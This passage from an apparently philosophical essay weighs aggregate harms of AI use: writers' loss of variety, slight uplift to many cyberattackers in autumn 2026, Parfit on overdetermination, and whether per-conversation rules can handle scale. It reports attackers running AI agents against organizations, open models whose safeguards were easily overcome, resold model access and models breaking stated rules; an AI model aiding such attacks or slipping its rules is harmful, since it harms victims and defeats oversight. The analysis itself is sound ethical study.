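| 50 | −150 | +100 |
| 51 | −153 | −398 |
| 100 | −300 | −300 |

If everyone uses the assistant, each writer again ends up 3 worse off. But if one of them stops, the other 99 are still well over the limit, so everybody's loss stays at 5 and the one who stopped has given up 2 for nothing. Given what the others do, each of the 100 uses makes things better by 2, so anyone who takes the single-act view will approve of them all and miss that the writers would be 400 better off in total if half of them stopped together.

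The set-of-acts view can count each use as part of a set that leaves everyone worse off, but it doesn't determine which 50 writers should stop. Parfit's principle C12 would have to be changed to cover this case, because it applies only when the result is worst if everyone acts, and here the total is worst with 51 users.

Kagan's argument about triggers saves the single-act view if writers don't know how many others use the assistant. If every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely, a writer has a one in 100 chance of being the 51st user and causing the group a loss of 500. The expected effect of using the assistant is then 2 − 5 = −3, the same as in the first version. But a writer who knows that nearly everyone uses it has no chance of being the 51st user, so this reason not to use it is gone once the harm has occurred.

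Real losses of variety may fall somewhere between the two versions. If two texts grow more alike only when both writers used the tool, the share of pairs that grow more alike is the square of the share of writers who use it. That is 1% of pairs when a tenth of writers use it, 25% when half do and 81% when nine tenths do. Under this assumption, the first users reduce variety very little, and later ones reduce it much more.

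As with the GPT-4o update, the release decision can be wrong on the single-act view even where every use is acceptable. If the company can expect all 100 writers to use the assistant, releasing it leaves them 300 worse off in total in both versions. But *Artificial Hivemind* suggests that models from several companies give similar ideas, so here too it might change little if one company held back.

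### Replies that nobody should have withheld

Someone who asks for a metaphor about time and gets a river has received a good metaphor, whereas the replies in the rice example contained an error and ChatGPT's replies in April 2025 contained too much praise. Withholding the river metaphor would leave that user worse off, and removing one use of it among millions would help nobody. If the overall loss of variety is morally problematic, the case fits Kahn's definition of essentially aggregative harm unusually well, because no single reply does wrongful harm.

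A developer might also be able to remove the harm without giving anybody less help. Suppose a model can produce ten equally good plots. If it gives every user the same one, all their stories start from the same place. If it picks one at random for each user, only about one pair of users in ten shares a plot, and nobody gets a worse one. This requires no coordination between copies of the model. It works only where several answers are equally good, so a question about how long rice keeps should still get the same answer every time.

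Chatbots choose words partly at random, but this adds little variety if training has made one idea far more likely than the rest. Jiang and colleagues found a possible reason why training has this effect. They collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and compared them with the scores of reward models, which developers use in training. The scores agreed less well with the ratings when people thought the answers were about equally good. Training on such scores could teach a model to prefer one of several equally good ideas.

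Some experiments suggest that keeping stories varied can take little effort. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, repeated the story experiment with plots that GPT-4o had written in the style of ten invented characters, such as a comedy-loving technophile from the Caribbean. Stories by writers who could use these plots were no more alike than stories written without AI help. There were only 97 stories, too few to rule out a small increase in similarity, and the reported results include no ratings of quality.

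Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, measured both the similarity of writers' ideas and the quality of their essays. Writers with one AI assistant had more similar ideas than writers without AI (0.748 against 0.735 on the study's scale). Writers with two assistants, each given a different role, scored 0.737. Both groups wrote better essays than people without AI, with no significant difference in quality between them. The difference in similarity between the two groups was just short of statistical significance, and writers with two assistants were more likely to feel overwhelmed or confused.

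Developers could also change a model's instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, so the models may mostly have spread their answers more evenly across the same ideas.

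Today's models can probably supply only so much variety. Dong and Yakura had models imitate each of their human writers, using details such as age, education and first language. The best of these simulations recovered about 75% of the variety of people working alone. Making the models' word choices more random helped only up to a point, and at the highest setting about one word in seven from one model was gibberish.

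Letting people supply the ideas avoids that limit. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, had chains of people and AI agents plan, write, review and revise stories. When one person planned the story and AI did the rest, the stories were more varied and were rated as creative as all-AI stories. Having people do the revision also increased variety, but made the stories less creative.

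Dong and Yakura found that individual writers' ratings rose only when AI supplied the metaphor, so someone who wants the best mark for one piece of work may still ask the chatbot for an idea. A developer can vary the ideas its chatbot offers without persuading that person to do anything differently.

### Whether anybody is worse off

One answer is that lost variety harms nobody. The writers in the story experiment produced better stories, so their readers get better stories than before. Nobody had a right to the stranger story that a writer would otherwise have written. Scanlon's comparison of individual complaints also seems to favour this answer, because no reader loses as much as a writer gains. And the missing ideas might have been bad, in which case a narrower range would be an improvement.

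Moon and colleagues tested this last possibility. They measured how much each human response differed from AI's responses to the same task, and compared this with nine outcomes, such as creativity ratings. Responses less like AI's did better on five outcomes and about equally well on the other four. For example, college application essays that were less like AI's received higher creativity ratings, and the applicants who wrote them later had slightly higher grades. So the ideas that AI rarely produces include plenty of good ones, though the study doesn't show how much anyone would miss them.

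The other answer is that lost variety does harm people, but mostly people other than the user who received the reply. Someone who reads fifty stories a year may enjoy the fiftieth less if it resembles the rest. A reader who would have loved a story that nobody wrote is worse off without it, even though they will never know. Parfit's arguments give good reasons not to ignore these losses just because they are small and can't be traced to a particular reply.

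Writers who don't use the tool can lose more than those who do. In the first version of the model, a single non-user among 99 users ends up at −4.95, while each user ends up at −2.95. Something similar may have happened on Change.org. Well-written petitions tended to do better before the tool arrived, but afterwards good writing predicted success less well, or even predicted failure. Someone who writes a petition carefully may no longer stand out when every petition is fluent.

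A third possibility is that a loss of variety is bad even if it is bad for no one, as some people think about the disappearance of a language. This would explain why the fading traces of authors' native languages might matter even if every author is pleased with the result. But it depends on a controversial view about value, unlike the explanations based on losses to readers and non-users.

The second answer seems the most convincing, but the model's figure for the harm, 0.05, is a guess, because researchers have often measured similarity but hardly ever measured how much it harms anyone. If the real figure is tiny, the writers' gains could easily outweigh the harm. A developer can justify offering different users different ideas without knowing the figure, provided the ideas are equally good, because the users lose nothing.

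## Slight help to many attackers

Some people who ask a chatbot for a translation or a piece of code mean harm, and a developer often can't tell them from the rest. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* reports that AI has removed the language barrier that once made Japanese companies difficult targets for foreign hackers. The help might be just a polite business email in good Japanese. Most people who ask for such an email have honest business in Japan, and one email makes a break-in only slightly more likely. But if thousands of attackers get this kind of help, it may cause a lot of harm in total.

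### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers exploited, and thought their tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools were AI agents running on software designed for authorized test attacks. They worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, didn't get tired and cost little to run. They were also easy to detect, and the NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

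Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator counted fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June, then 830 in the first 16 days of October, roughly eight times the daily rate in spring.

Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms about break-ins in October. Most had seen large increases, many of them between 30% and 100%, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). The Israeli company Sygnia had no staff left for new cases. On 29 October alone, it turned away as many victims as it had between January and June.

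On 5 December the FBI issued a new warning that attackers had been using AI in campaigns against organizations around the world, including governments and police forces, since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI didn't identify the attackers or say which American agencies they had targeted. *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) adds that the FBI gave no count of incidents and that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

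### How much of the rise AI caused

The NCSC and the FBI have seen attackers using AI tools, so AI's involvement is well established. Its share of the increase has not been established, and neither agency has published an estimate of how many attacks would have happened without the tools. Uplift depends on that number, because some attackers who now use an agent would otherwise have broken into the same company by hand, perhaps a week later.

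The Japanese figures are weaker evidence than they look. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve AI. It also points out that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies, so the 830 reports could come from far fewer attacks. The reports also reflect when breaches were discovered, so a company that looked harder in October might have found a break-in from August.

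The firms in the Reuters survey also report different trends. Sophos and Huntress had no more incidents than a year earlier. Rapid7 had 41% more, but the number of severe ones stayed level. If a firm's caseload rose by 60% and AI caused the whole rise, AI would account for 60 of every 160 cases, which is a minority.

The timing suggests that AI contributed, though. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported as late as 3 November that experts had seen a surge in the discovery of software flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a rise dating back to September. Reports of attacks may lag behind the attacks themselves. It seems likely that AI caused a substantial part of the increase, but nobody has shown whether it caused a quarter of it or most of it.

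The help may not always be slight. On 1 December the NCSC published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attacker who picked a healthcare organization in Argentina, gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and 90 minutes later had a way in. A novice who can do that has gained a great deal. A professional who could have broken in anyway mostly saves time and money, and the ethics of small contributions matters most for this kind of help.

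### What a test of uplift can miss

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set levels of dangerous capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. To test whether a model has reached one of these levels, a company may compare how well people do a task with and without the model. The company may also run the model on practice attacks and ask experts how much the results would help a real attacker.

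Anthropic's 2025 policy set one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had a similar threshold for helping novices create known biological or chemical threats, with the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. For hacking, Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework set a threshold at a model that could cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold. Companies often revise these documents.

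A threshold of this kind makes sense for weapons of mass destruction, where one successful novice could kill thousands of people. It works less well for cybercrime, where the damage comes from many attackers. A model that halves the cost of every attack falls far short of a tenfold reduction, but it could double the number of attacks.

Some thresholds do refer to total harm. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for hacking covered models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. In September 2025 Google DeepMind replaced its tenfold test with one based on additional expected harm on a severe scale. These thresholds are better, but a company can't tell whether its model meets them just by testing how well it hacks. It also has to estimate how many attackers will use the model, what they would otherwise have used and how many more attacks defenders can handle.

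### When slightly cheaper attacks overwhelm defenders

Suppose criminals spend a fixed amount each week on attacks, and 950 of those attacks lead to break-ins. Security firms can help 1,000 victims a week. A victim who gets help loses $100,000, and one who doesn't loses $500,000. An AI model then makes each attack slightly cheaper, but no more likely to succeed and no more damaging. The criminals spend their savings on more attacks.

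If the cost falls by a fraction s, the same money pays for 1/(1 − s) times as many attacks, so

break-ins = 950 / (1 − s)

| Fall in cost per attack | Break-ins a week | Victims turned away | Total losses a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 0 | $95 million |
| 5% | 1,000 | 0 | $100 million |
| 10% | 1,056 | 56 | $128 million |
| 20% | 1,188 | 188 | $194 million |
| 50% | 1,900 | 900 | $550 million |

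A 10% saving produces 11% more break-ins but 35% more losses, because there aren't enough security firms to help everyone. A criminal who used to manage 20 break-ins a year now manages about 22. That difference would be hard to distinguish from luck in a trial with a few dozen hackers. Even the model that halves costs would pass a test that flags only tenfold reductions, although it makes total losses almost six times as large.

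Once the firms are fully booked, some of the harm falls on people the helped attacker never attacked. An extra break-in at one company may take the last available team, so that another company, attacked by someone who has never used AI, gets no help. Nobody could find this harm by reading the first attacker's conversation with the model.

The example assumes that criminals put all their savings into more attacks. If stealing data is only part of their work, cheaper break-ins may not help them as much. When one of the companies that Sygnia turned away tried to pay its ransom, the gang replied that it was too busy and asked the company to wait. But lower costs may also attract new criminals, and then attacks would increase by more than the table shows.

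Suppose the 10% saving comes from 100,000 replies a week to attackers. Together these replies add about $33 million in losses, or $330 each on average. That is an ordinary expected harm, like those that build up when people take small risks many times. On the single-act view, knowingly giving an attacker such a reply can therefore be wrong, even though the reply will almost certainly make no difference.

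But if the developer can't tell who is asking, it has to consider everyone who gets the same help. If 100 honest users benefit for every attacker and each gains more than $3.30, the total benefits exceed the total losses. Whether that justifies the help also depends on how many small benefits it takes to outweigh a large loss to someone else, particularly when an attack closes a hospital.

### When others offer the same help

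A developer may argue that refusing would achieve nothing, because attackers would get the same help from another model. This defence raises the problem of overdetermination, in which several acts are each enough to cause a harm, so no single act is necessary.

Parfit imagined two gunmen shooting him, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can therefore say that his own shot made no difference. In 1984 Parfit answered that each acts wrongly because together they kill him.

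To identify who acts together, Parfit proposed looking for the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Requiring the smallest group leaves out bystanders. In his example of the two gunmen, Parfit would also have lived if the gunmen and a passing postman had all acted differently, but the postman had nothing to do with his death.

Suppose three developers offer attackers the same help, and any one of them could supply every attacker. If one or two withdraw, attackers can still get the help from whoever remains. The smallest group that could prevent the harm is all three, so each belongs to it. A fourth developer that later offers the same help joins the group too, because attackers could turn to it if the first three stopped. On this principle, the fact that the help is available elsewhere doesn't excuse a developer at all.

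Parfit's principle is less clear if the developers have limited capacity. Suppose attackers overwhelm the security firms only when at least two of the three developers supply them. Any two developers could prevent this by stopping, so three pairs qualify as the smallest group, and the principle doesn't determine which pair should stop.

In his 1988 draft, Parfit decided that he had been wrong about the gunmen. He distinguished what a person ought to do given all the facts (the objective sense) from what they ought to do given what they have reason to believe (the subjective sense). In the objective sense, he wrote, the two men "together acted wrongly" but neither did so individually. Neither shortened Parfit's life, and for moral purposes an act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

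Blame depends on the subjective sense, so this may not be a complete defence for the second developer. Parfit discusses several versions of the shooting, which have different implications for developers.

If neither gunman knows about the other, each expects his own shot to kill, and both act wrongly in the sense that matters for blame. Two developers might likewise release equally dangerous models in the same week without knowing each other's plans. If each had reason to think its release would do more harm than good, neither can excuse itself afterwards by pointing out that the other's model would have done the same damage.

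If the gunmen agree that both will shoot, each acts wrongly by agreeing, because neither would have gone ahead without the other's promise. Developers could do something similar without a formal agreement. If each announces that it will drop a safeguard when its rivals do, the announcements themselves can do harm by encouraging rivals to drop theirs.

The remaining version has no agreement, but each man has good reason to expect the other to shoot. Parfit held that if there is even a slight chance that enough others will hold back, a person should hold back too, provided that doing so has no downside. Any downside has to be weighed against the chance of success. In the example above, suppose the $33 million a week is saved only if all three developers withdraw their help, and each withdrawal costs that developer's honest users $1 million a week. A developer then has reason to withdraw if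 there is more than about a 3% chance that the other two will. If the others have published their models for anyone to copy, that chance is close to zero.

On Parfit's later view, the defence can succeed, but only if the help was available elsewhere. Often it isn't available on the same terms, since another model may be slower, more expensive or more likely to refuse. The evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed. According to Johnson, Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said at a hacker conference in November that many attackers did well enough with older open models whose safeguards were easy to overcome, which supports the defence. But the NCSC found that some attackers were using illegal resellers of access to AI models, which they would have had little reason to do if free models had served them just as well.

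If nine tenths of the help in the example would have come from elsewhere, the developer would still be responsible for about ten extra break-ins a week. Security firms were already at capacity, so those ten would add about $5 million in losses. A company that argues others would have provided the help anyway needs to estimate how much of it they would have provided, and it has an obvious interest in overestimating.

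Comparing each model with what is already available can also let harm grow step by step. If five releases in a row each make attacks 10% cheaper, the cost of an attack falls by 41% in total. In the example, there would then be about 1,600 break-ins a week and losses of just over $400 million, although every developer could say that its model added very little. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids this problem because its baseline is fixed.

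A developer doesn't deserve less blame just because other developers were also involved. Parfit rejected the idea of a fixed amount of blame to be divided, and wrote that the two murderers in his example don't each deserve only half as much as a single murderer would. Similarly, a criminal can be fully to blame for an attack without reducing a careless developer's blame.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

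One developer tried to make its model less useful to attackers, giving up some capability to do so. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes it as an open-weight model, meaning that Moonshot would publish its numerical weights for others to run. Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from the model's training text and practice tasks. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the company wanted to reduce the model's ability to find and exploit flaws while keeping its general programming skill.

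Filtering lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own hacking test by about a tenth, from 90.5% for a version without these measures to 81%. Moonshot says the filtered model was still better at cyberattacks than the previous Kimi model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company also says the model rivals the top American models on coding.

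The drop in the test score may overstate how much the filtering hinders a persistent attacker. If every attempt had an independent 81% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the unfiltered model. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that fails at a task once is likely to fail at it again. Still, an attacker with a long list of possible victims can give up on the difficult ones. Anyone with enough computing power can also train a published model further, perhaps on the kind of material that Moonshot removed.

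InternetUA reports that Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capability. This policy applies the "available elsewhere" defence. It makes sense if the main danger is an attack no existing model could carry out. But a model below that limit can still make familiar attacks cheaper, which is how the NCSC described the rise in autumn 2026. Publishing the weights also makes the help permanent, so a developer that later releases a similar model can truthfully say that attackers already have one.

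Moonshot's measures still matter. On the 1984 principle, a developer that gives attackers less help contributes less to what the group does, even if it remains in the group. On the 1988 view, the value of the filtering depends on how many attacks it prevents. It could prevent very few if attackers switch to another model, or quite a lot if many of them choose whichever free model is best, and the test scores don't show which.

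### The same help for defenders

Finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or to break in. Moonshot argues that open models can improve security because they allow more organizations to check their own software. If so, removing hacking skill from a model also makes it less useful to defenders.

Defenders have already gained a great deal from AI. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November that it was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". Some large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. When a software maker fixes a flaw, it can protect every customer who installs the update, whereas an attacker has to exploit the flaw one victim at a time.

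In the example, helping defenders as much as attackers would prevent the worst of the harm. If AI makes attacks 10% cheaper but also lets security firms handle 10% more cases, the firms can help 1,100 victims a week. With 1,056 break-ins a week, they turn nobody away, and total losses are about $106 million instead of $128 million. If AI also prevents more than about a tenth of the break-ins, there will be fewer break-ins than before.

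But attackers may benefit sooner than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker whose agent makes a mistake can usually try another target, while a company that lets an agent change its systems may end up shutting them down. Johnson mentions outages in the United States that seemed to result partly from organizations installing large numbers of fixes for flaws that AI had found.

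Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at America's National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but also clears the brush that feeds such fires. Organizations that survive may end up with safer systems. A small company that goes out of business in the meantime gets none of that benefit, so a developer can't justify the harm to that company just by pointing to better security later. The developer would have a stronger case if it gave defenders the model first and left them time to fix the flaws they found.

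## Whether a rule for one conversation can prevent harm that depends on scale

A developer can choose when to release a model and who gets it first, but after that the model has to answer each request as it arrives. When someone asks for a polite business email in Japanese, the model has the request, the developer's rules and perhaps some memory of the user, but not the number of other people asking for the same email that day.

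This limits what any single-interaction rule can do. Suppose a certain reply does no harm if a model gives it ten thousand times, but a great deal of harm if the model gives it a hundred million times. Then:

1. A single-interaction rule produces its verdict from the conversation alone.
2. The conversation is the same whether it is one of ten thousand or one of a hundred million.
3. So the rule produces the same verdict at both scales.
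4. The model should keep giving the reply at the smaller scale, and should stop or give it less often at the larger one.
5. So the rule is wrong at one of the two scales.

Rewording the rule can't fix this, because the conversation doesn't show how common the request is. A more capable model could guess that from the topic, but it would make the same guess in both cases.

The verdict is about the model's general practice. On the single-act view, which judges each reply separately, a particular reply may be blameless even when the practice is harmful. An example is the hundredth writer's use of an assistant that 99 others already use.

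The assistant that sends drivers down a quiet side street is a simple example. Suppose the street saves each driver five minutes if no more than 300 take it in an hour. If more take it, the street jams and each driver loses ten minutes. The table gives the total minutes saved in an hour under four rules.

| Rule | 200 drivers ask | 1,000 ask | 2,000 ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend the street to nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
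| Recommend it to everybody | 1,000 | −10,000 | −20,000 |
| Recommend it to a random 27% | 270 | 1,350 | −5,400 |
| Recommend it to the first 300 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Recommending the street to every driver who asks is right when 200 ask but does serious harm when 1,000 do. A rule against ever recommending it would be safe but would waste the street's capacity.

### Harms that such a rule can handle

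Only the fourth step of the argument can fail. It holds only if the number of replies changes the balance of good and harm, and that number doesn't change the balance when the effects of the replies simply add up.

The error about rice may look harmless in ten thousand replies and harmful in a hundred million, but each reply carries the same one-in-a-million risk in both cases. A rule can take this risk into account without any information about other conversations:

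give the reply only if benefit to the user > probability of harm × size of harm

The number of replies doesn't appear in the comparison because it would multiply both sides. If a serious illness is as bad as losing $100,000, the expected harm per reply is equivalent to losing ten cents. A correct answer about rice takes no longer to write than a wrong one, so a rule against the error is justified even if only one person asks.

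Scale still affects how much effort the developer should put into finding the error. If a thorough check of the model's food advice costs $50,000, it is well worth doing when a hundred million replies would cause $10 million of expected harm, but not when ten thousand replies would cause $1,000.

A rule for a single interaction can also work if its author took scale into account. A company that expects 1,000 drivers an hour can tell its model never to recommend the side street, and each copy can follow the rule without being given the reason. But the rule is right only while the number of drivers stays roughly the same. ChatGPT's audience tripled in less than two years, so a rule that suited it at the start might not suit it now, even though no single conversation would look different.

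### Scale in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is a set of rules that OpenAI, which knows a lot about scale, publishes for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the current version, dated 29 October 2026, as a reorganization around five values, one of which is minimizing harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

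The instruction covers the rice error, since a small risk of illness is a foreseeable consequence of one reply. It may not cover the traffic jam, because a copy of the model that advises one driver can't foresee a jam without information about the other 999 drivers. The instruction would cover the jam if "actions" meant everything all the copies do, but then no copy could apply it within a conversation.

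One of the Spec's "red-line principles" does mention scale. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promises not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the red lines unchanged. In the 2025 overview, OpenAI also mentions the risks of any system with hundreds of millions of users, and warns that a model's behaviour alone can't remove every risk. OpenAI wrote that overview mainly for human readers, and the direct instructions to the model come after it. The overview seems the right place for a promise about scale, because a persuasive reply looks the same whether it is the only one or part of a campaign aimed at millions, and OpenAI is much better placed than the model to find out which.

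OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar division, treating benefit to humanity as the company's goal rather than a direct instruction to the model. A good reason for this appears in a passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, where OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". A model that withheld a good metaphor because it thought literature was becoming too uniform would come close to doing that. If the model shouldn't weigh aggregate effects like this, OpenAI has to weigh them itself.

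The new Spec adds a subsection on how the model should use memories and other context to understand what a user wants. This doesn't help with harm that builds up across people, but it could help with harm that builds up in one person, since a model with memory might detect that it has agreed with the same user all month.

Mowshowitz also reports that controlling side effects is now a user-level principle, so a user can override it. That may be sensible when the side effect is a change to the user's own files, but it would be a poor model for rules about aggregate harm, because much of that harm falls on other people. For example, a writer who benefits from an AI-generated plot has little reason to prevent the loss of variety for readers.

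### Judging a reply as if everyone received it

A developer could have its model judge each reply as if it were going to everyone who would ask. This resembles Kant's test, which is to act only on a principle that you could will everyone to follow. In Kant's example, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, although he knows he can't. If everyone did this, it would stop working because nobody would believe such promises. Advice to take a quiet street also defeats itself, because the street isn't quiet if everyone gets the advice. An error about rice doesn't defeat itself when everyone gets it, but it does make more people ill.

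Under rule consequentialism, an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, so illnesses and traffic jams both count directly.

To apply either test, one needs to know how many people would ask and what would happen if they all got the reply. One also has to decide which requests count as the same. "Recommend the side street" fails Kant's test, but "recommend it to drivers whose surname begins with B" might pass. Philosophers have long worried about this problem for human principles. The problem is easier for a model, because the relevant conversations are those in which the model would give that reply. A developer can estimate how many there are by running the model on a sample of past requests.

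A yes-or-no version of the test can still give a poor answer. Applied to 1,000 drivers, it rules out recommending the side street to anyone, which loses the 1,500 minutes that 300 drivers could have saved. Rule consequentialists can avoid this because the best rule may involve chance. If each copy recommends the street with a probability of 27%, about 270 of 1,000 drivers will take it. The standard deviation is about 14 drivers, so the street jams in fewer than 2% of hours. With a probability of 30%, it would jam nearly half the time. The copies don't need information about each other's recommendations, but whoever sets the probability at 27% has to know that about 1,000 drivers will ask.

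Parfit objected to all tests of this kind in his 1988 draft. One theory he considered says that each of us should do our part in whatever pattern of acts would be best overall. In his example, two people get the best result if both choose B. The theory tells one person to choose B even if the other will certainly choose A, although the result would be better if both chose A. He thought Kant's test and the question "What if everyone did that?" had the same fault, because it can be "disastrous to ignore what other people will in fact do".

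He accepted that rule consequentialists would sometimes do better by ignoring their beliefs about other people, for instance when a joker had misled them. But he thought this policy would make things worse more often than better.

The objection is much weaker when one model answers everyone. In the same draft, Parfit wrote that what you do is part of the circumstances when I ask what I should do, but not when I ask what *we* should do. A developer that sets a rule for a hundred million replies is in a position like that of the "we". It doesn't have to take the other replies as fixed, because they all result from its own choice. For the developer, "What if everyone did that?" is a question about what will happen if it adopts the rule. An act consequentialist would ask the same question, since choosing the rule is a single act with those effects.

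The implications for a single copy of the model are less clear. If one copy refuses to recommend the street, it doesn't cause the others to refuse, but they have the same training and are receiving much the same message, so it is unlikely to be the only one that refuses. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should treat such a close correlation as if it were control. The developer doesn't have to settle that question, because its choice does cause all the replies.

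But Parfit's objection applies again when the outcome also depends on things the developer doesn't control. If a rival app already sends 100 cars an hour down the street, another 270 will jam it. The developer should therefore predict what everyone else will do, and ask what happens if all its own copies give the reply under those conditions. If the rival is making the same calculation, they have a coordination problem. Parfit borrowed Thomas Schelling's idea that people can often solve such problems without communicating by choosing the option that stands out. For two equal apps, that might be half the street's capacity each.

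A developer also can't assume that its own model will follow the rule. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between what developers promise in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and what their models do. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an early set of prompts for testing how well its models follow each principle, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announces a new suite of tests. If a model breaks a rule just 2% of the time, a hundred million requests still produce two million forbidden replies, so a developer that assumes perfect compliance makes the mistake Parfit calls "disastrous".

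### Limiting how often the model gives a reply

In the table, recommending the street to the first 300 drivers does at least as well as any other rule at every level of demand. Such a limit doesn't require a forecast of how many people will ask, but all the copies have to share a running count, so it is no longer a single-interaction rule. Someone also has to know the number at which harm begins.

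Setting a limit and counting toward it are both feasible for traffic. Nobody knows what the limit should be for flattery or political persuasion, and it isn't obvious what to count, because two replies can flatter their users equally without sharing a sentence.

A limit also treats similar people differently. The 301st driver gets the slower route only because of when they asked. That is tolerable when they lose five minutes, but it would be hard to defend if the model were rationing advice about an overdose.

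People who badly want the reply can also get round the limit by asking again, so it can stop honest users more often than attackers. Suppose a model refuses one request in ten at random, to reduce the help it gives attackers. An honest user who asks once has a 10% chance of being refused, while an attacker who tries again from a second account has only a 1% chance of being refused both times.

Limits work best when the model has an equally good alternative to offer. For example, a model that has suggested one plot often enough can suggest another without making anyone worse off.

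### Deciding at release

A developer can prevent the harm by not releasing a model whose replies would do too much of it in total, as OpenAI could have done with the flattering GPT-4o update. But the developer has to know how the harm grows with use before many people have used the model.

Tests of individual replies can't rule out harm that builds up over a system's use. In October 2026 Li and colleagues named one version of this problem "trajectory neglect". They define it as underestimating harms that depend on the history of a system's use, because safety work concentrates on catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. They argue that finding no unacceptable reply in a sample doesn't show that a system is safe for sustained use. In their view, this is true even of a sample that contains long conversations, if the testers label only the final answer.

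They give several reasons why people overlook these harms. Anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, and a company can assign a team to fix it, but a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no such record. Causes are also hard to separate. If a user becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be contributing, or the user may have turned to it because they were already lonely. A researcher who wants to measure the change also has to decide what would count as harm, compared with what and over how long.

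The logical point is sound, because a tester who labels replies one at a time will give the same labels to a harmless series and a harmful one if every reply in both is acceptable on its own. This doesn't show that sustained use is harmful, and Li and colleagues don't claim that it does. They cite a four-week experiment in which the kind of chatbot and conversation assigned to participants had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. Participants who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they chose how much to use it, so the extra use may not have been the cause.

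Their argument is also mainly about one person's history, so observing people over time would solve only part of the problem. A company that observed a thousand testers for a year might discover that they were growing dependent on its chatbot, but it wouldn't learn what happens to a street or an election when a hundred million people get the same advice.

Li and colleagues want companies to report what their safety evidence covers, including which patterns of use they tested, on whom, with which memory settings and for how long. One objection is that long studies are expensive and may delay useful products. Li and colleagues reply that a tool for an isolated task needs much less evidence than a permanent personal adviser, and that companies can try out reversible safeguards in the meantime.

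Developers who consider only the model may also miss effects that come from the product around it. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who tells a company's support chatbot "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, a second service classifies the case as a crisis, the language model writes a suitable reply to a crisis, and a moment of stress ends up as a formal report. Someone who tested only the language model would have found nothing wrong. Here the effects accumulate through the parts of one product, while in the traffic jam they accumulate across many users, but a developer that tests only its own part will miss both.

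Since the developer can't know everything in advance, it has to choose under uncertainty, as in another of Parfit's examples. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, with equal probability, and the water is rising. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine wherever they are. The third gate is the right one to close, even though someone who knew where the miners were would choose one of the other two.

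Suppose similarly that a developer doesn't know whether the side street can take 300 cars an hour or 1,000. Sending about 270 is fewer than ideal either way, but it saves about 1,350 minutes in both cases. Sending all 1,000 would save 5,000 minutes if the street can take them and lose 10,000 if it can't. The developer can start with 270 and raise the number gradually while watching for delays. A gradual release makes sense only if the developer can reverse it. A company that publishes its model's weights, as Moonshot does, can't take them back, and officials don't rerun an election because a chatbot was biased.

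### Watching totals and adjusting

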